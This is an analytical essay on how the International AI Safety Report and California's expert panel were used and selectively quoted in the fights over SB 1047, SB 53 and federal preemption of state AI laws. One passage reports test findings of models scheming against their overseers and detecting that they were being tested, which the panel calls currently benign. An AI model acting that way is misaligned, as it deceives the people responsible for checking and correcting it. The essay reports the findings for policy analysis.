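Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the developers. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training (at least $10 million for any covered model), or 30% for repeat offences (at least $30 million).

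Some opponents of SB 1047 appealed to a consensus document. Researchers at several free-market think tanks wrote to Wiener and the legislature that the bill was "broadly inconsistent" with the direction that the US Senate's bipartisan working group on AI had suggested, and that California would become an outlier. The group, made up of two senators from each party and led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024 after nine "AI Insight Forums" and a series of off-the-record briefings (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

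The think tanks were right about the document's general direction. It contains "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and asks for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, according to *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. But the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* lists "areas of consensus" and adds that it is not an exhaustive menu of proposals. Because such a list leaves out whatever the senators disagreed about, the absence of strict safety rules shows only that they had not agreed on any, not that they had considered and rejected them. Four legislators wrote the roadmap to set priorities, and unlike the reports described so far, it does not assess how dangerous AI is.

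The comparison with the Senate came near the end of the letter, after longer objections to the bill's cost, its liability rules and its effect on open-source AI. The opponents would probably have written much the same letter without the comparison.

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill on 6 September, on behalf of a coalition of business groups. It objected to regulating "a technology that does not yet exist" for threats that did not seem imminent, and said that the federal government was already acting. It also argued that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it judged a model's risk by its size. It compared the bill's liability rules to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. As an alternative, the Chamber suggested an executive order or a bill the following year that might build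 on standards from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body.

Other industry groups told Newsom that the harms SB 1047 addressed were "entirely theoretical". They supported this with one academic study, which they quoted as finding that language models posed no existential threat to humanity. None of these letters mentioned the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had been public since May.

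### What Newsom asked for

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints at length, he gave two main reasons. First, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Second, he would not settle for a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

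Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence and science.

For that analysis he turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li is the computer scientist who, before the Paris summit, asked policymakers to put aside futuristic scenarios. Yet her panel did not dismiss severe risks for lack of observed harm.

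### What the panel wrote

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published as a draft on 18 March and in final form on 17 June. It "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", but unlike the International AI Safety Report, it offers policy advice, in the form of eight principles for officials writing laws.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, had also worked on the International AI Safety Report, as had several of his colleagues on the panel, and Yoshua Bengio reviewed the California draft. The panel's account of what AI can do and how it might cause harm builds directly on the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, and the panel quotes that edition's whole passage on the evidence dilemma.

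It then does something with the dilemma that Bengio's team, under their rules, could not. Since the evidence is thin, the panel says, governments should adopt policies that produce evidence, such as compulsory disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting accidents. The earlier inequality needs one more term to show why this might appeal to people who disagree about the risks. Let *V* be the value of the evidence that a rule generates, for instance by revealing sooner whether a harm is on its way. The rule is then worth adopting if

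*p* × *e* × *L* + *V* > *C*.

Suppose the loss *L* is 100 and a skeptic puts *p*, the chance that the harm arrives before firm evidence of it, at 0.05. The panel gives no such figures. A strict rule with an even chance of working prevents an expected loss of 2.5, so the skeptic will reject it if it costs 5. A disclosure rule with a one-in-ten chance of stopping the harm prevents an expected loss of 0.5. If it also produces evidence worth 1 (*V*), its total benefit is 1.5, and the skeptic should accept it at a cost of 1. Someone whom no evidence would move sets *V* at zero and would still reject the rule.

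The panel also takes a broad view of what counts as evidence. It includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave, and historical comparison, and points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Three of its comparisons are about delay or concealment:

- Researchers knew about security flaws in the early internet, but policymakers responded to individual incidents. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant to count the machines online, disabled or slowed 5–10% of them within a day.
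- Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful and paid for public statements stressing doubt.
- ExxonMobil's own models predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative.

The panel uses the tobacco and energy industries to argue that a company's disclosures are not enough unless someone independent can check them, an approach it calls "trust but verify". It says it does not mean that AI companies share those industries' motives. It also gives examples of rules that worked without ruining an industry, including seat belt requirements and building codes.

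More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft, and academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions. Some objected that AI companies, which publish safety reports voluntarily, were more cooperative than tobacco firms had been. Others said that AI auditing was too immature to rely on. In the final version, the panel strengthened its criticism of rules based only on computing power, discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, and advised the state to define reportable incidents narrowly at first so that trivial reports would not hide serious ones.

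The most quotable change was a set of new paragraphs on risk. The panel wrote that evidence that models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and evidence of "loss of control concerns", had grown even since March. Much of this evidence came from the companies, including Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks. The panel also cited tests in which models schemed against their overseers or detected that they were being tested. It called these effects "currently benign" but thought they might foreshadow harm.

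The California report is a little careless in places. It repeats the 94% result for OpenAI's o3 without adding that the test covered only troubleshooting questions. In Bengio's 2025 edition, some experts expect society-wide harm within a few years, but the California report's summary of the same disagreement says "within the next few months". That looks like a slip, and the bill's supporters do not seem to have exploited it.

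### Supporters and the word "unclear"

Wiener had started 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. On 8 July, three weeks after the panel reported, he amended it to require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

In his statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener said that the panel had emphasised "the growing evidence" for severe harms such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The July text of the bill contained a similar finding. But Bommasani and colleagues had written that the evidence for these risks was "unclear but growing", and had distinguished them from harms with clear evidence, such as scams and biased outputs. Wiener left out "unclear", a small but clear case of selective citation.

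It was also unnecessary, because the bill mostly required companies to disclose things, and the case for disclosure is stronger when the evidence is unclear. The bill's co-sponsor, the Secure AI Project, seems to have understood this. In a letter it wrote with a coalition of technology equity groups, it quoted the full phrase, "unclear", and said that SB 53 would both address these risks and gather more evidence about them. The coalition acknowledged that the panel had endorsed no bill, but matched four of its recommendations to clauses of SB 53: published safety practices, published test results, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It did not mention that the panel had called outside assessment of risks "essential". The bill did not require such assessment at that point.

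After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *What They Are Saying* accurately quoted the panel's sentence about growing evidence on weapons and loss of control, and said that the report endorsed no specific legislation. The release leaves out "currently benign", which appears two paragraphs later in the panel's text. Readers would need that qualification to judge whether models were already slipping out of control. But the release was arguing that companies should report deceptive behaviour by their models, and behaviour that is harmless now can still be worth reporting.

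### The evidence dilemma as an answer to critics

The committee's staff made the most prominent use of the International AI Safety Report. In their analysis for the hearing on 16 July, they first describe frontier models and their dangers. They then write that critics consider the evidence too limited to justify regulation, and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. "Responding to this dilemma", they write, the report led by Bengio "has warned" of the dangers of acting too early and of waiting too long. They quote both halves of the warning in full.

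The staff quote the whole passage, which most people don't, but their introduction to it is less fair. Bengio's team was not responding to critics, and the first half of the passage is the critics' own argument. A reader who skims will take the whole passage as a warning against delay. Later in the same document, the staff more carefully present the dilemma as a consequence of risks that are still the subject of "ongoing scientific inquiry and debate".

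The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wrote that Newsom's veto message had emphasised "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma". The message does not use that phrase, and it predates the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report by four months. The committee's staff had used the panel's vocabulary to describe an older argument. Carol Weiss called this diffuse kind of influence "enlightenment". Here it helped Wiener, because the wording presented the governor's objection as a problem that a better bill could solve.

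In its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) moved the quotation from the first page to the background section. By then the argument was mainly about the bill's details.

### What the trade groups quoted

The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for a veto in 2024. In July 2025, it and other trade groups opposed SB 53 "unless amended", complaining mainly that the bill departed from the panel's report. They no longer argued that the threats were not imminent. They quoted the experts repeatedly and asked the legislature to follow them more closely.

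The trade groups' best quotations were about which companies the law should cover. The panel had written that measures of training compute might work best as an initial filter. It had also written that general thresholds based on a company's properties, such as its size, seemed undesirable because small firms could build risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The groups quoted both points correctly against a bill aimed at "large developers".

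They left out a qualification from the same chapter. Bommasani and colleagues say that a threshold should match its purpose, and that if the purpose is to encourage start-ups, an exemption based on revenue or headcount may be appropriate. The committee had that purpose when it added a $100 million revenue threshold in July. It could also cite the panel's doubts about relying on computing power alone. Both sides could therefore cite the chapter, but its full text doesn't clearly support either.

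The trade groups' argument implies a law that covers every dangerous model regardless of the developer's size. Such a law would reach more companies, including start-ups, yet the groups warned in the same letter against stifling innovation in "lower-resourced environments". The legislature instead narrowed coverage by raising the revenue threshold to $500 million.

In September the trade groups used the report less fairly. The amended bill required large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they were using internally. The groups objected that the panel "warns against this level of disclosure", and quoted its advice that companies should take care when disclosing details of specific vulnerabilities. But that advice is about what to tell the public and when. In the next paragraph, the panel says that companies can share sensitive commercial information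 with the government "at little risk", provided the government keeps it secure. The groups could fairly have demanded proof of that security, and they did ask for "ironclad safeguards", but they could not fairly claim that the panel opposed such reporting.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. It does not quote the panel in the passages the committee printed. It calls the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and argues that companies would have to prepare for hypothetical harms instead of demonstrable ones. It also criticizes a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July text.

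Some objections did not depend on the expert report and had more force. The trade groups compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. They said a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, and that developers should not answer for changes other people make to their models. The legislature at least partly addressed the first two objections. It required less detail, allowed redactions, and let companies amend their incident reports later, but it kept its fixed deadline and rejected a 60-day period for correcting violations.

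### Anthropic and half of "trust but verify"

The industry was divided, and Anthropic supported the bill in September. The company wrote that the panel had endorsed "trust but verify" and that SB 53 implemented this principle through disclosure requirements rather than the previous year's prescriptive technical mandates. It said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and argued that without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back their safety work.

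Anthropic's reference to the panel is only half right, because disclosure covers the "trust" part but not verification. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent mechanisms are necessary to check what companies say. When Anthropic wrote, the legislature had just removed outside audits from the bill. The law keeps some whistleblower protection, which the panel says helps with verification, but reports from employees are not a substitute for inspections.

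The audit requirement had been in the bill for less than eight weeks. The July committee added it with Wiener's agreement, quoting the panel at length and remarking that teachers do not let students grade their own exams. Auditors would have checked every year whether a company was following its own safety protocol. The requirement would have started only in 2030 because the industry said there were too few qualified auditors.

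This was already a narrower idea than the panel's. Bommasani and colleagues mainly wanted large numbers of independent researchers to test the models themselves, with legal protection from companies that threaten in their terms of service to ban them. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its protocol learns little about whether the protocol was good. Neither the July version nor the final one protected outside researchers in this way.

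### What reached the law

The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on the 29th. The table compares the panel's advice with the committee's July version and the text that became law.

| The panel's advice | Committee version, July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Large developers publish protocols "in specific detail" | Large developers publish a more general framework and must follow it |
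| Publish the results of tests before release | Full results of risk assessments | Summaries, including how far outsiders took part |
| Independent assessment of risks | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | None | None |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees who work on safety risks |
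| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Reports to the Attorney General within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same deadlines, but to the Office of Emergency Services, and several kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt |
| Thresholds that officials can update | The Attorney General may change the definition of a large developer | The Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature decides |
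| Disclose data sources and how people use the models | Not covered | Not covered |

The maximum fine also fell, from $10 million for repeat violations to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The law does, however, make it illegal for a company to break its own published promises.

One piece of the panel's advice survived better than the table suggests. The panel had told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, with older technology such as search engines as the baseline, and the trade groups pressed for the bill to follow this more closely. The final text excludes risks from information that people can already find publicly in a similar form. It also says that the other source must be something *other than a foundation model*, the type of general-purpose model the law covers. In effect, for harm from information,

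*m* = *R*(new model) − *R*(public sources that are not AI models).

This baseline depends on what is in libraries and on websites, and it does not rise each time a company releases a more dangerous model. A developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. The legislature avoided, perhaps unintentionally, the "boiling frog" problem that Bengio's team describes, in which each release looks harmless compared with the previous one.

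### Cover for a veto, or a way to a law

On a cynical reading, Newsom commissioned the panel to make his veto look respectable. The report cannot have informed the veto, because he had already made that decision. Several arguments in his veto message, especially the one about size and risk, match those in the business coalition's letter three weeks earlier. His objection about coverage also looks weaker in hindsight. He vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, then signed SB 53, which covers only models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and applies its strictest duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. If he had been worried about small, dangerous models, SB 53 should have troubled him more than SB 1047 did.

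Newsom's promise of an expert report fits what Christina Boswell calls the legitimising function of knowledge, in which having respectable experts matters more than what they find. It was not a legitimising use in the narrower sense, because there was no report to cite in September 2024, but the promise of one served the same purpose. Some of the evidence he asked for already existed, since the interim International AI Safety Report had summed up the state of knowledge four months earlier.

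Even if Newsom convened the panel as political cover, it ended up constraining him. He had said he would accept safety rules if they rested on science. When his own experts reported that the evidence had grown and recommended disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, Wiener could put their recommendations into a bill. Newsom could still have vetoed it, but he would have needed a new reason. The panel's effect on him mattered most because the legislature had already passed a much stricter bill the year before.

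The trade groups' letters support the same conclusion. In 2024 the groups disputed whether California should act on these risks, but in 2025 they accepted the panel's report as the standard and disputed thresholds, deadlines and redactions. They may have expected a bill anyway, but a shared reference document made it easier to bargain over one.

A third explanation is that SB 53 passed because it required less of companies than the vetoed bill. It included no power to stop a release, no new regulator, no compulsory shutdown mechanism and, in the end, no audits. Much of it required companies to do what the most careful of them were already doing. A bill like that might have passed in 2024 without an expert panel.

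The audits are the best evidence for choosing between these accounts. If the panel's authority had been driving the process, its support for independent checks should have protected them. The legislature instead removed them, along with cover for contractors and the Attorney General's power to update the rules, in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says were made "to address opposition concerns". The advice that survived was mostly advice that at least part of the industry could accept. Weiss's conditions for direct use fit this case well. The California report reached officials while they were making a specific decision, and its findings were clear enough to turn into clauses. It met all of her conditions except the one about powerful opposing interests, and the legislature dropped the advice that those interests opposed.

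So the panel probably made a law possible by removing the governor's stated objection, but it had little say over how strong the law would be. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. That review will cover the disputed $500 million threshold, a test of company size of the sort the panel cautioned against.

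## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

Opponents of laws like California's SB 53 wanted the federal government to stop states from passing them. They sought preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Since 2025 they have tried a ten-year moratorium, an executive order and a draft bill that would replace state rules with federal ones. Their broadest argument was that regulation is premature until someone has shown that AI causes harms existing law cannot handle. Although this argument depends on evidence of harm, the leading statements on both sides quoted hardly any of the experts who summarize that evidence.

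### A learning period

Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that had welcomed JD Vance's speech in Paris. In April 2025 he asked a House working group to override state AI laws (Thierer 2025, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*). If members couldn't agree on that, he wanted them to bar most new AI rules at every level of government for a fixed time. He argued that this would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and let policymakers find out which problems needed rules. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI.

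His main evidence was the volume of state legislation. By the end of March 2025, state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The count overstates the burden because most bills fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals for frontier models had failed, while milder ones that mirror company practice had become law.

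Thierer also pointed to two earlier pauses. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, and in 2004 it held back federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. Both industries grew. Congress first passed the internet tax ban for three years but made it permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause now runs until 2028, 24 years after it began. A legislator who votes for a learning period may therefore be voting for something much longer. The spaceflight pause was narrower than the one Thierer wanted, since it covered only the safety of people who chose to fly, and regulators could still protect people on the ground.

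Congress nearly adopted a version of the idea that summer. The Republican budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. State lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties objected, the ban lost support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*. Given that margin, even the ban's supporters must have voted to drop it, so the vote is a poor guide to how many senators accepted the argument for waiting.

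### What Thierer took from the House task force

The most readily available consensus document was the 273-page report that the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published in December 2024. It contains 66 key findings and 85 recommendations. Members of Congress wrote it after hearing witnesses, so it records what politicians of both parties could agree on rather than an expert panel's assessment of risk.

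The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes pro-innovation policies, praised the report the day it came out, in *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision* (2024). Thierer's view was more mixed. In Frazier, Thierer and Patja's podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (2024), he welcomed the report's sober tone and noted that "flexible" or "flexibility" appeared more than twenty times. He was especially pleased that the task force had found limited evidence for restricting open models, but acknowledged that it wanted more study of whether such models could help with biological or nuclear weapons.

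He had testified to the task force in favour of preempting state laws and had met "a very icy reception". Its report recommended only a study of the issue, which he called "chickening out". The complaint is odd because he wanted a learning period for AI, and the task force took roughly the same approach to preemption by choosing to study first and legislate later. He could reply that the costs of state laws were already visible, with hundreds of bills moving.

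When he wrote to the House working group four months later, he dropped the complaint. He quoted the task force's line that the United States must "safeguard our current leadership position", added a similar line from the Senate's AI working group, and argued that a patchwork of state laws would undermine that goal. The quotations are accurate, but he didn't mention that the task force had declined to endorse preemption, the very question he was addressing. A reader who knew this would conclude that the task force shared his goal but hadn't accepted his way of reaching it. This is a mild case of selective citation, since some of the House members he was writing to presumably knew their own chamber's report.

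Elsewhere in the filing, he introduced Obernolte as the task force's co-chair and quoted him saying that AI regulation should be mainly federal. That was Obernolte's own opinion, and it went further than his task force had.

The body of the filing cites no assessment of what AI can do or what harm it might cause. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out nine weeks earlier. Thierer drew on Vance's Paris speech three times.

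In the podcast, he had called fears of catastrophe "hypothetical concerns" with "no basis in reality" and blamed science fiction for them. Bengio's panel also used the word "hypothetical" for loss of control, but it reported that experts were divided about the years ahead, which is hard to reconcile with "no basis". Frazier and colleagues do not mention his claim, though the panel's work could have tested it.

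### What defenders of state laws cited

Defenders of state AI laws mostly cited actual cases. Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a statement for a House hearing in May 2025, lists people AI had already hurt: children who killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them, people wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and consumers defrauded by fake avatars. J.B. Branch, the consumer group's technology advocate, wrote, "These are not theoretical harms." The statement also lists state actions, including bans on deepfake pornography in two-thirds of states.

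This was the defenders' strongest argument. Anyone who wants proof of harm before regulating has to accept regulation where the proof exists, and the ban would have blocked nearly all state AI laws, whether the harms they addressed were proven or speculative. Branch named no consensus report, though he could have made the point harder to dismiss by citing the harms that the 2025 edition of Bengio's report treats as established.

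His evidence that regulation does no damage was weaker. He cited the valuations of leading companies, such as OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, as evidence that the industry was booming under existing state laws. But the state laws most likely to burden those companies did not exist yet or had not taken effect. Colorado's broad AI act, which he cited as a model, was not yet in force, and legislators there later delayed it because of its costs and confusing provisions. The valuations show that laws against deepfakes hadn't hurt the companies that build the largest models, but few people had claimed that they did.

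Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told a House hearing in September 2025 that when "we can be sure that harms will result, but we cannot be sure how", stopping states from adapting meets the legal definition of recklessness. He was describing one half of the evidence dilemma, though he didn't use the term. His argument supports the states' power to react quickly more than it supports any particular law, since a legislature that can't tell how harm will arise can't easily write a rule to prevent it.

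### Evidence that nobody has to collect

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a response to the demand for proof. Casper, who compared the summit to a climate conference without climate change, had also helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

The researchers agree that policymakers need evidence, but they object to a standard of proof so high that some risks can never meet it. They argue that evidence about AI is skewed because developers hold much of it and choose what to publish, and because industry funds or employs many of the people who do the research. Harms that are easy to count also get more study than diffuse ones, and familiar harms more than new ones. A high standard of proof therefore systematically favours inaction on the risks that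 are hardest to measure, whatever their size. The researchers also draw on the history of the tobacco and fossil fuel companies, as California's panel later did.

The history shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic. It doesn't show that Thierer's was, and a demand from an interested party can still be right. The argument about skewed evidence is stronger, because it applies even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that some harm is real. Nobody has to look for it, so even if it is real there is a 90% chance that no evidence turns up. After a year of silence the skeptic should still put the chance at

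(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

Now suppose companies have to test for the harm and report it, so that a real one would stay hidden only 20% of the time. After the same silent year the figure falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

An absence of reported harm becomes reassuring once someone is required to look for it. A skeptic of AI risk who expects to be proved right therefore has a reason to want reporting rules, perhaps more reason than an advocate has.

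Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell therefore conclude that regulation can produce the evidence it is supposed to wait for. They propose fifteen goals for such rules, including registering models, assessing their risks, letting outsiders test them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these goals don't restrict what companies can build. California's expert panel made much the same recommendations four months later.

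Thierer's argument for a learning period looks weakest on this point. He wrote that a pause would "help us gain knowledge by testing predictions and policies", but nobody can test a policy that Congress has forbidden. A general moratorium on AI rules would also have covered disclosure rules, so governments would have learned about the effects of unregulated AI mainly from what companies and the press chose to reveal.

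However, rules meant to produce evidence can fail to do so. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from California in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the state's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory, general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock thinks the law's light touch is good on the whole, but even an uninformative disclosure takes work to write.

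### What needless rules cost

The best reply to the three researchers is that rules cost money whether or not the harm occurs. *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that a company serving the whole country must meet the strictest requirement of every state at once, and that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they fall hardest on small firms. It cites a study in which regulation acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and cut innovation across the economy by 5.4%.

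Those figures match a paper by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen on French labour rules that begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. They are good evidence that some regulation slows innovation, but little evidence of what a safety report would cost a developer with billions in revenue. People who argue for waiting thus ask for direct proof that AI does harm while relying on indirect proof that AI rules do. They could answer that no one can directly prove that the rules do harm without passing them, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make the same argument about evidence of harm from AI.

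The logic of the reply doesn't depend on those figures. Let *q* be the chance that a feared harm ever arrives, *F* the loss from its first occurrence, and *C* the cost of a rule that would prevent it completely. Acting now costs *C* for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the harm never comes, and *F* + *C* if it does, because people suffer the first occurrence and then adopt the rule anyway. Waiting is cheaper on average when

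*q* × (*F* + *C*) < *C*, which is the same as *F* < *C* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If *q* is 5%, waiting is better unless the first occurrence costs more than nineteen times as much as the rule. A legislature that passed twenty such rules would, on average, need only one of them. Thierer's instinct to wait and then respond is sound for a fake celebrity advert or a bad chatbot recommendation, and it probably served the internet well.

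The inequality also shows when waiting for proof is a mistake. Waiting works when the first occurrence of a harm is small enough to learn from. An engineered pandemic or an irreversible loss of control would not be. For harms that have already happened, *q* is 1, and waiting saves nothing. So the demand for proof can't be a single standard for everything called AI, but the moratorium treated it as one. The International Center for Law & Economics partly concedes this when it says that risks on an existential scale are matters for Congress, though it doesn't say what Congress should do about them.

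The burden of complying with many different state laws is a separate argument for a federal ban, and a better one than the absence of harm. The first state to require incident reports produces new information, while the tenth produces mostly copies and adds its own forms and deadlines. CSIS found that New York's law sets a flat 72-hour reporting deadline, while California's deadlines depend on severity. This favours one national disclosure rule over ten state ones, but doesn't support having no rule at all.

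### From "too early" to "whose job"

After the Senate vote, the argument from evidence became less prominent. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told a House subcommittee in September that Congress should override state rules on frontier models because the costs spill over state lines and state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He accepted that light federal rules, including new transparency requirements, might be necessary. In April he had proposed pausing federal rules as well as state ones.

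The White House argued along similar lines. In December 2025, after Republicans dropped a block on state AI laws from the defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*), President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the administration told Congress that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Whether AI development crosses state lines is a legal question that no finding about risk would settle.

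Then on 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing unit. In exchange, according to Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, for three years states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at AI model development, but they would keep their general laws and their laws on how people use AI.

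Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in place of the state laws. A year later he was sponsoring a draft bill that included disclosure, incident reports and outside audits, all of which are on Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's list of rules that produce evidence. According to Bullock, the sponsors took parts of the transparency section almost word for word from SB 53, a California law. The moratorium would have blocked that law. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept replacing state safety laws with federal ones. But the draft bars state laws "specifically regulating" development, a phrase with no precedent in preemption law, and he expects courts to apply it to more than safety laws.

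McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats on AI found the draft inadequate for the scale of the problem. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, however, had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

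In July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, put the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they presented as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). After the November elections, Londono wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). He saw an opening for light-touch rules, which are quite different from a ban on making any rules.

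### A report that neither side picked up

The International AI Safety Report played no visible part in these fights. The table shows what the main statements relied on instead.

| Statement | Evidence offered | Consensus documents named in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer, April 2025 | Number of state bills, growth of the internet economy | House task force and Senate working group, on American leadership |
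| International Center for Law & Economics | Cost estimates from other kinds of regulation | None |
| Public Citizen, May 2025 | Individual harms, company valuations | None |
| Thierer, September 2025 | Number of state bills, governors' complaints, Europe's record | None on risk |
| Sponsors of the draft act, June 2026 | Threats to security, safety and jobs, stated in general terms | House task force |

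Other letters and speeches may well cite it. But these are prominent statements, and even the sponsors drew little on the House task force. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Franklin says that the draft "builds on" the task force. The official summary credits the task force's recommendations once, in a section on training teachers. The task force had asked for a study of preemption.

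Thierer could have quoted the panel's warning about acting too early, and Richards its warning about waiting too long. They may have thought that a report that Britain commissioned and thirty governments backed would not persuade a Republican committee worried about Europe's influence. Much of the later argument was also about whether states or the federal government should regulate, a question the panel doesn't address. Trahan said she came to back a federal bill because of a single product, Anthropic's Mythos model, and its unprecedented hacking abilities.

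In Sacramento, Newsom's panel and the committee staff had brought Bengio's International AI Safety Report into the debate. Washington's closest equivalent to that panel was the House task force, which published its findings six weeks before the first full edition of the report came out.

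## The United States in 2026: support withheld, then model testing

Members of Congress mostly ignored the International AI Safety Report in their fight over state laws. In February 2026 President Trump's administration went further and declined to back the new edition. Yet by June it had agreed pre-release tests with more AI companies, and Trump had signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. Many observers attribute the change to Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find flaws in software alarmed officials in April. If they are right, a demonstration of what Mythos could do changed the administration's policy within weeks, which the expert report had not done in a year.

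### An edition without American backing

American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the final version. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, confirmed this when the report came out on 3 February. About thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not reply when a journalist asked about the decision.

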